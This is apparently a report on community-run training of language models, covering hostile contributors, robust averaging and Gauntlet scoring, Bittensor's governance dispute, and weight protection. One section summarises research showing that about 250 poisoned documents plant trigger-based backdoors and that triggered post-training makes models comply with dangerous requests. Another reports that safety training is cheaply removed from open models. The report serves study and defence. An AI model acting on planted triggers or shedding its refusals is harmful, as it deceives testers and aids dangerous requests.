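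Contributors did most of the computing for this stage of training, but it included no tasks about politics, religion or economics, and none of the five tests would reveal a change in the model's views. A student who asked INTELLECT-2 about oligopolies would therefore probably get an answer shaped mostly by Alibaba, which had no part in the run.

### Open collections of training tasks

Prime Intellect invited people to write training tasks as well as lend computers. Its team argues that many people can write tasks at once and that the work benefits from specialist knowledge. A pharmacist, for example, could write problems about drug doses that a programmer might not think of.

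The company later opened the Environments Hub, a public registry of such tasks. Each entry contains problems, instructions for running a model on them and a way to score the results. An author can combine several scores with different weights and use another model as a judge, so tasks can teach values too. For example, a teacher could publish 500 questions on economic policy and give most of the score for accuracy and the rest for explaining the strongest opposing view.

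Prime Intellect used the registry to train INTELLECT-3. It trained the model on about 21,000 mathematics problems, 29,000 in science, 12,000 in logic and 9,000 in programming, along with tasks in web research and software engineering. The collections for mathematics, science, logic, programming and web research are on the Hub under Prime Intellect's name. Many of the problems came from collections that other groups had published, so outsiders influenced the model's skills, but Prime Intellect decided which problems to use and how to score them.

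Even a simple scoring program involves judgment. The mathematics checker marked a noticeable number of correct answers wrong, so the team had a second model review every answer the checker rejected. This gave the second model's makers some influence, too, over which answers earned a reward.

A registry lets anyone propose a task, and a task in a standard format is easy to adopt. Proposing tasks gives contributors more influence than lending a graphics card does, but the coordinator can ignore their work. Their influence would be more secure if the coordinator promised to include any collection of tasks that met published standards, or let them vote on part of the training mix.

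They can also train a model themselves. To check its web-research tasks, Prime Intellect trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with only 4 billion weights. After a short round of imitation training, the model improved steadily over 122 steps of reinforcement learning. A university could probably afford to teach a small open model a skill that large developers had neglected in the same way, though the result would still be built on Alibaba's model.

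Prime Intellect also built INTELLECT-3 on another company's base model, that of GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese developer Z.ai. INTELLECT-3 scored 8 per cent higher on a programming test than Z.ai's own finished model, so post-training can add considerable skill to the same base. But Senghaas and colleagues did all the training on 512 chips in a single cluster, so INTELLECT-3 was not a community-run model.

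### Public input without pooled computing

Pooling computing and taking public input are separate choices. Covenant-72B was trained with pooled computing, but the coordinator's team picked the examples that taught it how to answer, without public input. Collective Constitutional AI took public input but did not pool computing.

A pool could make both. A panel drawn by lot could write the guidelines, and the pool could collect at least ten judgments on each question and announce in advance how it would combine them. This need not be very expensive. If each of Community Alignment's 233,319 comparisons took two minutes, the raters' pay would total about $220,000 to $700,000. The coordinator would also have to commit to using the results, because a panel whose advice it could discard would have no more authority over the model than Covenant-72B's participants had.

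## How contributions are checked and what a hostile contributor can change

Contributors with no authority over a model could still try to change it through the updates they send, so those updates have to be checked in any run open to strangers.

Not all bad updates come from hostile participants. A network that pays for computing gives people a reason to fake the work, for example by copying somebody else's update or registering the same machine twice. Machines also fail, fall behind or send numbers in the wrong format, and honest participants may spoil their updates while trying to earn more. The most worrying participant wants to change how the finished model behaves without anybody noticing.

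### Why a plain average is unsafe

Suppose four honest nodes propose to change one weight by 0.008, 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012, and a fifth sends 50. The average is 10.008, nearly a thousand times what any honest node proposed. The fifth node can also aim for a particular result. If node $i$'s update $u_i$ counts with a fixed share $\lambda_i$, the hostile node $h$ can produce any total $T$ by sending

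$$u_h = \frac{1}{\lambda_h}\left(T - \sum_{i \neq h} \lambda_i u_i\right)$$

Long cites a 2017 result by Blanchard and colleagues that no linear rule, which multiplies each update by a fixed share and adds up the results, is safe. If nobody limits the size of updates, a single hostile node can defeat such a rule. Giving that node a smaller share does not help, because it can send a proportionally larger update.

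Other rules limit the damage. The median takes the middle value. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values, one of each in this example, and averages the rest. Clipping shrinks any update above a set limit, here 0.02, down to that limit before averaging.

| Rule | Change to the weight |
|---|---|
| Average of the four honest nodes | 0.010 |
| Plain average of all five | 10.008 |
| Median | 0.011 |
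| Trimmed mean | 0.011 |
| Clipping at 0.02 | 0.012 |

The median works as long as fewer than half the nodes are hostile, because the middle value then always lies within the range of the honest ones. A trimmed mean tolerates as many hostile nodes as it drops from each end, which must also be fewer than half. With clipping, there is no such threshold, and the possible damage grows in proportion to the share of hostile nodes. If each contribution is clipped to a maximum size of $c$ and a share $w$ of the nodes is hostile, they can add at most $w \times c$ to the average.

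These guarantees cover one weight in one round. A hostile update within the honest range can still shift the result slightly, and a shift of 0.001 per round adds up to 1 over 1,000 rounds if later honest updates do not correct it. According to Long, researchers have devised attacks that make models almost useless despite such defences. He also cites a guarantee for networks in which nodes don't need access to all the data, but it holds only while at most 9.09 per cent of nodes, or one in eleven, are hostile. In an average Covenant-72B round, with 17 participants, that limit would allow one hostile participant.

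### What a filter does to unusual data

Now suppose the fifth node is honest but trains on Bengali text, while the other four train on English. For a weight that matters only in Bengali, the four propose no change and the fifth proposes 0.03. A plain average changes the weight by 0.006, and clipping at 0.02 changes it by 0.004. The median and the trimmed mean leave it unchanged in this and every later round. Error feedback does not help, because the node has already sent its change and keeps no record of it.

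Someone who looks only at the numbers can't tell a speaker of a minority language, such as Bengali, from a saboteur. This problem mostly disappears if the coordinator assigns text at random from a common pool, because every node then gets a similar small amount of Bengali.

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, the scoring system that Covenant-72B later used. Gauntlet scales all updates to the same size before averaging them, on the assumption that participants train on similar data and honest updates will therefore not vary much in size. If an update from training on Bengali text were three times the usual size because the model still predicted Bengali badly, scaling would cut it to a third of its original size.

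Strict filters therefore suit projects in which the coordinator chooses the text. If speakers of small languages contribute their own text, the same filters may discard much of it. FlexOlmo avoids this problem because it does not average its experts.

### How Gauntlet scores updates

Gauntlet's main test is whether an update improves the model. A validator measures the model's error $L$ on a small sample of text $D$, applies a scaled-down version of one participant's update $\Delta$, and measures the error again:

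$$\text{score} = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta, D)$$

Here $\beta$ sets how much of the update to apply. If the error falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002. A made-up update will usually make the model worse and score below zero.

These scores vary a lot from one round to the next, and a validator has time to test only a few participants. In the first live run, which trained a model of 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds, validators tested five participants per round. They ranked the five and used the rankings to update a long-term rating for each, much as online games rate their players.

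The validator multiplies this rating by a second number, which tracks how consistently a participant passes the comparison between assigned and other text. This number stays near zero for people who copy someone else's update, and so does their final score. The validator also runs quick checks on a larger group to see whether each update arrived on time and in the right format, and whether the participant's copy of the model is no more than about three steps out of date. Each failed check cuts the second number by a quarter, so five failures in a row leave less than 24 per cent of it.

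The final score determines both pay and influence. In the 1.2-billion-weight run, only the 15 highest-scoring participants were included in the average, each with an equal share. Pay rose with the square of the score, to discourage people from splitting their hardware into many nodes. If scores were proportional to computing power, one node with ten chips would earn ten times as much as ten nodes with one chip each. Squaring the score makes fake identities less profitable, but it also favours people who own more hardware.

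The resulting model did about as well as one the team trained conventionally. Both scored 51.0 on HellaSwag, and they scored 59.2 and 58.9 on a set of easier science questions. The comparison is approximate because the team could not tell exactly how much text the participants had processed.

In simulations, the ratings rose for a node that processed twice as much text as the others and fell for one that was three rounds behind. The simulations did not test for a participant who trains properly while adding a hidden behaviour. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that malicious behaviour could go undetected, and that a bad update could do harm before the sender's score falls. Scaling limits that harm, since each of 15 equal participants contributes less than 7 per cent of the average.

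The team that designed Gauntlet wrote the scoring rule, and in practice the people who choose the test text decide what counts as an improvement. An update that taught the model to discuss oligopolies more fairly would earn nothing unless it also helped the model predict that text. Several validators can put up deposits in the network's coin, score participants and combine their results. But for simplicity, the validator with the largest deposit supplied the list of participants whose updates counted.

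### How Agora's Authorizer screens machines

Agora relies more on checking machines before they join. The Authorizer can test whether a machine is powerful enough, reachable by other nodes, and running an unmodified copy of the software. It also requires each node to prove its identity, so Pluralis can ban a contributor who misbehaves. For Pluralis-8B, a machine needed a 24-gigabyte graphics card, at least 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds.

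An approved machine receives a digitally signed pass, which other nodes can verify without contacting the Authorizer. The pass soon expires, so Pluralis can remove a contributor by refusing to renew it. The Authorizer also assigns each machine to the part of the model that most needs computing power. This is mainly to prevent bottlenecks, but it also means contributors cannot choose which layers to work on.

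During the Pluralis-8B run, the Authorizer refused 99.98 per cent of 3.3 million requests to join. The run was full in 89 per cent of these refusals, and the request was malformed in another 10.5 per cent. Less than half a per cent failed for any other reason, such as modified software or an unreachable machine, so the high refusal rate is not evidence of frequent attacks.

Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that Pluralis cannot directly confirm that a machine is doing its work once it has joined, though the company can see whether the machine is still present and serving the right part of the model. New machines whose copy of the weights is out of date spend 500 steps catching up before they affect the average, and the software shuts down a machine that fails two out of three averaging rounds. These rules protect the run more from slow or unreliable machines than from hostile ones.

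Agora averages the nodes' weights, giving more influence to machines that have processed more text. Blanchard and colleagues found this kind of linear rule unsafe. Because Pluralis's machines do the averaging, contributors can't tamper with the calculation, but they can still send bad numbers. The main protection against that is the software check at entry.

Scoring each contribution as Gauntlet does would be harder in Agora, because a machine that holds only a few of the model's layers can't measure the whole model's error. Long notes that the robust methods he surveyed for networks without a central server do not extend to models split among nodes.

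Pluralis writes the admission rules, and during a run it can change the hardware requirements and the limit on participants. The rules select contributors by their equipment, software and connection, regardless of what those contributors want the model to become.

### Repeating the work and taking deposits

Long describes another approach, in which contributors put down a deposit and validators repeat a random part of their work. A contributor whose result is wrong loses the deposit. Suppose the work costs $c$ to do and pays $r$, validators check a share $p$ of it, and a cheat who is caught loses both the pay and the deposit $S$. Faking the work is then a bad bet if

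$$p(r + S) > c \quad\Rightarrow\quad S > \frac{c}{p} - r$$

For work that costs $1 and pays $1.20, checking 5 per cent of it requires a deposit of more than $18.80. Checking only 1 per cent is cheaper for the network but raises the deposit to more than $98.80, which shuts out people who cannot afford to tie up that much.

Validators also can't require an exact match, because computers round numbers as they calculate. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Different machines may add numbers in a different order, so validators have to accept small differences, which leaves a little room for manipulation.

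*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes stronger forms of verification. Some chips can certify which program they ran, and cryptographic proofs can show that a calculation was correct without anyone repeating it. Long wrote in 2024 that there was no effective way to produce such proofs for training at the scale of the largest models.

When validators check a contribution by repeating the work, they judge it by whether it followed the coordinator's recipe. A contributor who found better settings or trained on additional text would fail the check, even if the update improved the model. Gauntlet would reward the same contributor, so it gives people more freedom in how they train, but they still don't decide what counts as success.

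Deposits work best against people who cheat for money. Someone determined to change the model may be willing to lose the deposit, and Long notes that outsiders could even sacrifice their deposits to derail a dangerous run.

### Hidden behaviour planted through the text

The training text may be harmful even if every node does its work correctly. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harmful text it takes to plant a hidden behaviour. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

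Researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents to the training text. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase, and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

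Developers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. These results suggest that the number of harmful documents matters most. One plausible reason is that when a rare phrase appears only in the harmful documents, adding ordinary text gives the model no other example of what should follow it. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model also needs a certain number of training steps on harmful documents, which could explain why 100 documents were too few.

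What an AI tutor usually says about oligopolies is harder to change, because many ordinary documents mention them. An attacker would have to outweigh a large share of those documents, and 250 planted ones would probably make little difference. The greater danger is a tutor that answers normally in every test and changes its answer only when a question contains a particular phrase.

The findings also apply to post-training. Souly and colleagues trained one of Meta's Llama models, and later OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on data that included harmful examples. The models learned to comply with dangerous requests when a trigger was present, and Llama almost always refused them without the trigger. Again, the number of harmful examples mattered more than their share of the data.

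The pretraining experiments covered only simple behaviours, gibberish and a switch from English to German, in models no larger than 13 billion weights. If 250 documents of the same length were also enough for Covenant-72B, they would make up about 0.00004 per cent of its training text.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German, and the rate depended on how the harmful text had been mixed in. Developers can therefore use clean text late in training as a partial defence, but it may not remove a hidden behaviour completely.

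### Whether public data removes the risk

Long argues that community-run training eliminates the risk of poisoned models. Companies keep their data and recipes secret, so users can see that a model is generally useful but have no guarantee of how it will behave in a particular situation. In a community run, he writes, the design, data and algorithms are public, as are any changes to them.

Publishing the data makes some problems much easier to find. A teacher or researcher could check which economics textbooks an AI tutor was trained on and how often the training recipe repeated them. Outsiders could also test the effect of a suspicious source by training a small model with and without it. Long's argument is strongest for choices the developer made openly or carelessly.

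Inspecting the training text is much less effective for finding a few documents that somebody has tried to hide. If the average web page in Covenant-72B's training text had 1,000 tokens, there would be about 1.1 billion pages. One person reading a page a minute, day and night, would need about 2,100 years. Software can search faster, but somebody has to specify what to look for. Verifying where a page came from does not solve this either. Allen and colleagues point out that trusted computing can confirm the source of data but not whether the data is correct.

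A published recipe also does not prove that every participant followed it. Long claims that people would know of any alterations, but that depends on reliable verification, and he says in the same paper that effective proofs for this kind of work do not yet exist. Outsiders also could not examine the full weights of the unextractable models he favours for signs of tampering.

A company's closed run has many of the same weaknesses. It usually learns from the public web too, and Souly and colleagues warn that hostile people could infiltrate the outside contractors who write examples for post-training. The company does know its staff and doesn't accept updates from strangers, but outsiders can't search its data and would struggle to tell whether the company itself had planted a hidden behaviour. Community-run training gives outsiders more to inspect but attackers an additional way in, so it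 is not clear which approach is safer overall.

The coordinator of a community run could also plant hidden behavior in the model, since it often controls the most sensitive steps, such as the averaging in Agora and the post-training of Covenant-72B. Publishing the pretraining data does not reveal what happened in those steps.

A project could make its openness more useful by keeping every update. In Covenant-72B, participants put their updates in online storage that the others could read. The settings Lidin and colleagues report imply about 12 million text tokens and 2 gigabytes per update, or roughly 93,000 updates and 180 terabytes for the whole run. If someone later discovered a hidden behaviour, investigators could use the saved updates to rebuild the model round by round and see roughly when the behaviour appeared and whose updates the network had accepted. This would take far less computing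 than training the model again. It might not identify the culprit, because an honest participant assigned the harmful text would have sent an update that helped plant the behaviour.

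## Who controls the network that runs the training

Whoever can change a network's software can change how it checks updates, whom it pays and who may join. Long's case against concentrated power therefore depends on the people who pool their computers also sharing control of the network, because otherwise a different small group would make the decisions.

### Layers of control

Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B on Bittensor, a network that hosts many AI projects and pays contributors in its own coin, TAO. Bittensor records payments on a blockchain, a ledger that several computers keep jointly. Each project, or "subnet", has its own coin and an owner who pays a registration fee and sets the project's rules. According to CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*, an article on a Swiss crypto news site, each subnet also has up to 192 "miners" who do the AI work and up to 64 validators who score it.

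As a subnet owner, Covenant AI could choose its own recipe and scoring rules. Other people controlled the layers above:

- **Software.** Three people, known as the Triumvirate, hold the keys to the program that runs the whole network, and any two of them can approve a change. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* describes them as employees of the Opentensor Foundation, which created Bittensor. The foundation has not published their names.
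- **Ledger.** Only approved computers can add transactions. The Rao Foundation, which develops the core software, runs them.
- **Rewards.** The software creates new coins and divides them among subnets by a formula. Holders affect the result by staking, which means committing coins to a subnet while still owning them. The Triumvirate can replace the formula.
- **Money.** Subnets depend on people who buy and stake their coins, and those people need not supply any computing.

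The code is public, and for one upgrade in August 2026, the Rao Foundation's *Runtime 448 (proposed)* explained how to rebuild the program and compare it with the published version. Outsiders could check the change, but only the Triumvirate could approve or block it.

Prime Intellect fills most of these roles itself, from approving participants to writing the scoring program. It promises contributors a share in ownership, but that share doesn't necessarily include a vote on how the network runs. Nous Research's Psyche network coordinates its training runs through a program on a public blockchain. This helps outsiders see what happened, but whoever can replace that program or choose the runs still controls the network.

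A volunteer association could give each member one vote, as Inference Cooperative does. That requires proof that each member is a different person, which is hard to get in a network where anybody can register several machines. Weighting votes by coins avoids this problem, because splitting coins among ten accounts adds no votes, but it gives richer members more voting power.

### What coins can decide

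People earn TAO by doing AI work, scoring that work or owning a subnet, and anyone can buy TAO. A subnet's owner receives 18 per cent of its new coins. Bittensor sold no coins before it opened in 2021, so investors got no early allotment, but the first participants earned coins when few others were competing for them.

Holders of Bittensor's coin once had an indirect vote. The December 2024 version of Bittensor's *Governance* describes a Senate of up to twelve members that had to approve the Triumvirate's proposals by majority. Seats went to the validators with the most stake behind them, so small holders could only take part by backing one of these validators with their own stake. The developers have since removed the Senate. According to the mid-2026 version of *Governance*, holders now have no vote on the blockchain, but they can still influence where rewards go.

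Restoring votes would not necessarily give most members much say. Suppose three investors hold 40, 25 and 20 per cent of a coin, and 1,500 people share the last 15 per cent equally. The largest investor and either of the other two would together have 65 or 60 per cent of the votes, enough to overrule the other 1,501 holders.

The small holders could decide a vote only if the other two investors opposed the largest one. With everyone voting, the largest investor would then need more than 1,000 of them and the other two would need more than 500. Now suppose many stay at home, so that small holders cast only $x$ per cent of all possible votes. The investors with 25 and 20 per cent win without their help if

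$$45 > \frac{85 + x}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x < 5$$

If fewer than a third of the small holders vote, any two investors can win. The small holders then cannot change any result, even if 400 of them vote.

### How concentrated the holdings are

*Bittensor Protocol* (2025) found that the richest 1 per cent of wallets, the accounts that hold coins, held 90 per cent of the stake in the median subnet. They held less than half in only three subnets. Rewards were more evenly spread, and the top 1 per cent received a median of 24 per cent.

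The paper also gives a concentration index, the sum of the squares of everyone's shares. It equals 1 if one wallet holds everything and $1/n$ if $n$ wallets hold equal amounts. The index was about 0.14 for stake, as if seven wallets held equal amounts, and about 0.06 for rewards, as if 17 did. For the imaginary coin above, it is 0.26, which corresponds to roughly four equal holders.

One person can own many wallets, so control may be more concentrated than the wallet figures suggest. It may also be less concentrated, because one wallet can hold coins for many customers. The figures show who could steer rewards in 2025, but not who could change the software.

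Some large stakes belong to investment firms or pass through them. Yuma, a subsidiary of the investment group DCG, has staked more than $200 million, according to Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise*. That article is based on a company announcement. CVJ.CH valued all TAO at about $3 billion earlier in 2026, which would make Yuma's stake around 7 per cent of the total. Some of the stake may belong to clients, but whoever directs it can move rewards between projects without providing any chips.

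### Why Covenant AI left Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, weeks after publishing Covenant-72B, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network's governance "decentralization theatre". In the statement quoted in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), he accused Jacob Steeves, one of Bittensor's two founders, of controlling the Triumvirate and making changes "without process and without consensus".

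Steeves had led the Opentensor Foundation until February 2026 and was now a core developer at the Rao Foundation. He had also invested in Dare's teams. According to *Conviction*, a blog post by kaijmorris that criticizes Covenant AI, Steeves had also worked on Covenant AI's training code and bought its places on the network.

Dare accused Steeves of four actions against the company. Steeves replied the next day in a post quoted in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

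| Dare's charge | Steeves's reply | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended rewards to Covenant AI's subnets | He had no power to do so; he sold some of his coins in three subnets that were not running | Sales could reduce a subnet's rewards without any special power |
| He took away the team's power to moderate its community channels | He temporarily stopped Dare deleting "genuine, honest criticism", then restored the ability | Steeves admits a temporary restriction but disputes the reason |
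| He retired the company's infrastructure without its agreement | He was not sure what this meant | Dare's quoted remarks give too little detail to check |
| He used large, visible coin sales to apply pressure | The sales came to less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams | Both men agree that he sold; his motive is disputed |

Dare and Steeves could both be partly right about the rewards. According to Bittensor's roadmap, from December 2025 each subnet's share of new coins depended on how much TAO people moved into or out of it. In a simplified example, if holders add a net 60 TAO to one subnet and 940 to all the others, that subnet receives 6 per cent of the new coins. If one backer then withdraws 50 TAO, the subnet's share falls to 10 out of 950, or about 1 per cent.

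Steeves said he had no privilege that ordinary holders lacked. Even if that is true, a backer with a large stake could do far more damage than a contributor with one machine. Steeves justified the sales by saying that the subnets were set to destroy nearly all the coins meant for contributors. The ledger could help establish the size and timing of the sales, but BTC-ECHO, a German crypto news site, said in its report on the exit that nobody had independently confirmed Dare's charges.

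Steeves did not answer the broader charge that he controlled the Triumvirate, and outsiders can't easily settle it because the key holders are unnamed. Control was centralised, however, according to the roadmap, which was last edited seven weeks before the dispute and described Bittensor as "an operationally centralized project" in transition. The foundation had kept control to protect the network while it grew, and planned to hand it over in stages.

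Dare's complaint therefore applies more strongly to Bittensor's publicity than to its technical documents. Opentensor Foundation's *The Bittensor Delegates Charter* describes openness and decentralisation as "immutably written into its code", but two key holders could have approved a change to that code.

### What changed after the dispute

Steeves's first response was to promise a new rule on who owns a subnet. Previously, an owner could stop working and still collect 18 per cent of the rewards, according to Learn Bittensor's *Conviction*. Under the new system, called conviction, people lock up a subnet's coins to build a claim to its ownership. Arbos (2026) reports in *The V431 Upgrade* that a July release allowed people to contest ownership and tied each subnet's rewards to the average price of its coin over time.

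In August the developers made takeovers harder. A challenger now needs a matured claim that covers more than 18 per cent of a subnet's eligible coins and is larger than the owner's. Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) puts the median cost at 3,915 TAO, or about $1 million at the price just after Covenant AI left. A challenger's claim takes about 43 days to gain most of its weight, while an owner's counts immediately. No challenger was ahead in any of the 88 subnets old enough to change hands.

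These rules restrain subnet owners, as Covenant AI once was, but do not change the Triumvirate's powers. A separate reform would add a check on the Triumvirate. Developers were working on it in February, and TaoDaily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported in May that Steeves, known online as Const, expected it that summer. It was still not in use when the developers updated Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* on 3 August. According to Blockworks, Steeves now aims for full decentralisation by about December 2027.

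Under the plan, up to 20 appointed people could propose changes, and two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve them. A panel of at most 32 could then object. Half the panel's seats would go to accounts with the largest stakes and half to owners of the subnets with the highest-priced coins. A change would take effect after one or two days unless at least 51 per cent of the panel voted against it, so not voting would in effect help it pass. People who supply computing would get no seats unless they also had large stakes or owned a leading subnet.

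An earlier draft let each half of the panel replace a Triumvirate member every six months. Under the August version, replacements go through the same process as other changes, so the Triumvirate would vote first on whether to replace one of its own members.

### Whether a network spreads power more widely than a company

Long expects power to be less concentrated than in a company, even when larger contributors have more say. Bittensor gives this some support. Anyone who can pay the fee can start a subnet and choose its recipe, whereas a company's management can stop any project it dislikes. Stake is also far less concentrated than in a company with one owner, which scores 1 on the index above.

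A company with thousands of shareholders may score lower than Bittensor, but its shareholders can usually elect the board, while TAO holders cannot elect the Triumvirate. Bittensor spreads control over individual projects more widely than a typical company does, but not control over the software that all the projects depend on.

Bittensor is not the network Long proposed, in which contributors would own and govern a model together. But he also wants their ownership credentials to be transferable, so that people can pay to use the model. Contributors with electricity bills to pay would have a reason to sell their credentials, and investors could buy them. Unless votes stayed with the original contributors, a few buyers could end up controlling a network that began with thousands of owners.

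A pool can pay for computing in coins without giving anyone a vote. Allen and colleagues write that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only", and that decentralised governance has yet to see real adoption in mainstream AI.

### What the right to leave protects

Supporters of these networks can reply that members don't need votes if they can leave, because key holders who treat people badly will lose projects and their own coins will lose value. Covenant AI's exit shows that this threat is real. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours, and Dare's team said it would continue its work elsewhere.

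Covenant AI's right to leave the network protected it, but its departure hurt people who had relied on the project. The company could take its staff, its methods and a copy of its published model. Contributors could move their machines to another project, but when Covenant AI announced that it was leaving, it did not offer them a vote on the decision. Anyone who held $1,000 of TAO before the price fell and sold at the bottom got $843. Some users on X complained that the team had not warned its community.

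The conviction system is meant to prevent such a sudden exit. TaoDaily's *Bittensor subnet owners on conviction* describes a version in which the network automatically locks an owner's rewards. Once the owner starts to withdraw, half of the remaining locked amount becomes available every 20.8 days, which leaves about 5 per cent locked after 90 days. Steeves locked up his own holdings too, according to TaoDaily's *Bittensor isn't going anywhere*. Slower withdrawals give small holders time to sell before an owner does, and also make it more expensive for an owner to leave in protest at the Triumvirate.

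Bittensor has carried on without Covenant AI. At a conference in September 2026, a team called Chutes announced an 8-billion-weight training run that had cost $6,500, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's press release *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026). Covenant AI, the network's best-known training team, hurt the coin's price when it left, but the Triumvirate still needed only two signatures to change the rules for everyone who stayed.

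## Who can copy or change the finished model

Covenant AI could leave Bittensor without losing its model because it had already published the weights. Anyone else can copy and change them too. For example, a school can download Covenant-72B, retrain it to explain oligopolies differently and keep that version for years, and neither Covenant AI nor the people who supplied the computers can prevent it. Pluralis is instead working towards a model that exists only inside the network and that people can use or change only under the network's rules.

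### How little it takes to retrain an open model

A model that refuses to help with a crime may still have the relevant knowledge from pretraining, so someone who wants its help only has to make refusals less likely. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists early experiments in doing this. One team undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model for under $200, and another needed only about 100 examples. Training on even harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, so a school that trains a model could weaken them by accident.

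Researchers have since looked for safeguards that survive retraining. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), retraining on fewer than 100 examples could still reverse them. One such safeguard, unlearning, is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that it tends to hide the knowledge instead, and that training on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken the best unlearning methods. Some models now resist thousands of steps of retraining, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

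Leaving dangerous text out of pretraining works better. In an experiment cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), this made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning about biological hazards as post-training safeguards did. Anyone who retrains such a model has to teach it the subject from the beginning.

Leaving material out of the training data can't protect a model's opinions in the same way. An AI tutor must be trained on the arguments for and against oligopolies to explain them, and retraining can then make it favour either side. Even if a panel drawn by lot spent months writing principles for the tutor, a company could download the model, train it to defend oligopolies and offer it to schools the following week.

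Open weights give outsiders influence that they would otherwise have to request. For example, other developers built the multilingual chatbot BLOOMChat on BLOOM. The community that trained the original can keep and recommend its own version, but it can't ensure that people who use the model get the values the community chose.

### What BLOOM's licence can enforce

BLOOM's makers tried to keep some control over the model through its licence. They published the software under the ordinary Apache licence but put the weights under a Responsible AI License. The latter lets anyone use, alter and share the model but prohibits certain uses, including giving medical advice and predicting whether a person will commit a crime. Anyone who shares the model or an altered version must apply the same restrictions.

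To enforce these terms, somebody has to discover a breach, identify the user and bring a case. A clinic that advertises a medical adviser based on BLOOM is much easier to find than a person who runs the model at home to write fraudulent letters, and that person is unlikely to care about the licence. It is also unclear in many countries whether copyright protects weights, which could weaken a claim against someone who never agreed to the terms. The licence is therefore most likely to influence companies and public bodies that have money and a reputation to lose.

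BLOOM's licence also restricts how people use the model, but not which opinions it expresses. A firm could retrain BLOOM to defend oligopolies without using it for a forbidden purpose. Covenant-72B's Apache licence has no list of forbidden uses.

### How a network could keep its model

Even when a model is split among nodes, an attacker could copy it by leaving and rejoining the network under different names until they had collected every part. To prevent this, *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the parts so often that those from different times no longer fit together.

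Suppose a model has two parts, each with one weight. The first multiplies its input by 3 and the second multiplies the result by 4, so together they multiply by 12. The network picks a random number, say 2, multiplies the first weight by it and divides the second by it. The weights are now 6 and 2, which still multiply to 12. The network then does the same with 5, which gives 30 and 0.4. A thief who copied the first part before this second change and the second part after it would have 6 and 0.4, which multiply to 2.4 instead of 12.

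In a real model, the weights on either side of a boundary form two grids of numbers, $V$ and $U$, and the network uses a random grid $T$ that it can reverse:

$$(VT)(T^{-1}U) = VU$$

For a model that passes on lists of 2,048 numbers, $T$ has about 4.2 million entries. The nodes discard $T$ after each change, but neighbouring nodes briefly hold the latest one, so an attacker could still match parts that are one change apart. An attacker therefore needs to get every part within three consecutive time steps (the periods between changes) to copy the whole model.

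If a model has $S$ parts with $R$ copies of each, and an attacker controls a share $p$ of the nodes, the chance of getting every part within a given set of three steps is

$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^{3R}\right)^S$$

The following table assumes ten parts, ten copies of each, and a change every 30 seconds. A million changes then take nearly a year.

| Attacker's share of the nodes | Chance in three given steps | Chance over a million steps |
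|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | About 1 in 2 billion |
| 1% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | About 76% |
| 10% | 65% | Almost certain |

This assumes that the network assigns nodes to parts at random at every step. Long and colleagues suggest keeping each node on the same part, which would make theft harder. Even so, the method protects much better against one dishonest contributor than against a large group working together.

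### What the tests have shown

Long's team applied 10,000 changes to two small open models, with about 0.5 and 1 billion weights, and the models predicted text as well as before. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed the models' answers by about 3 per cent. The team also trained GPT-2, an older OpenAI model design, in three sizes, and the final errors were within 0.01 of those from ordinary training.

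In another test, the researchers joined mismatched parts of a model with 1 billion weights and retrained the result. Reaching the chosen quality took at least 60 per cent of the computing needed to train from scratch. An attacker with the resources to do that could probably train their own model. But all the tests were simulations on a single machine, so they don't show how well the method works over the internet or against attackers who study the timing of messages.

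Pluralis-8B doesn't fill that gap. Avraham and colleagues describe the changing weights as an extension of Agora. Their run used AdamW, an optimizer that keeps two running averages of past gradients, but Long's team designed its training method for optimizers that keep only one.

Avraham and colleagues also write that no single party ever has the full weights. But Pluralis ran machines in all seven stages, and its machines saved the backup copies that new contributors downloaded. The company could therefore have assembled the whole model, even if no contributor could.

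Keeping the weights secret also doesn't prevent imitation. A rival could ask the network's model many questions and train another model on the answers, much as INTELLECT-3 learned from text that R1 generated.

### Why paid ownership depends on secrecy

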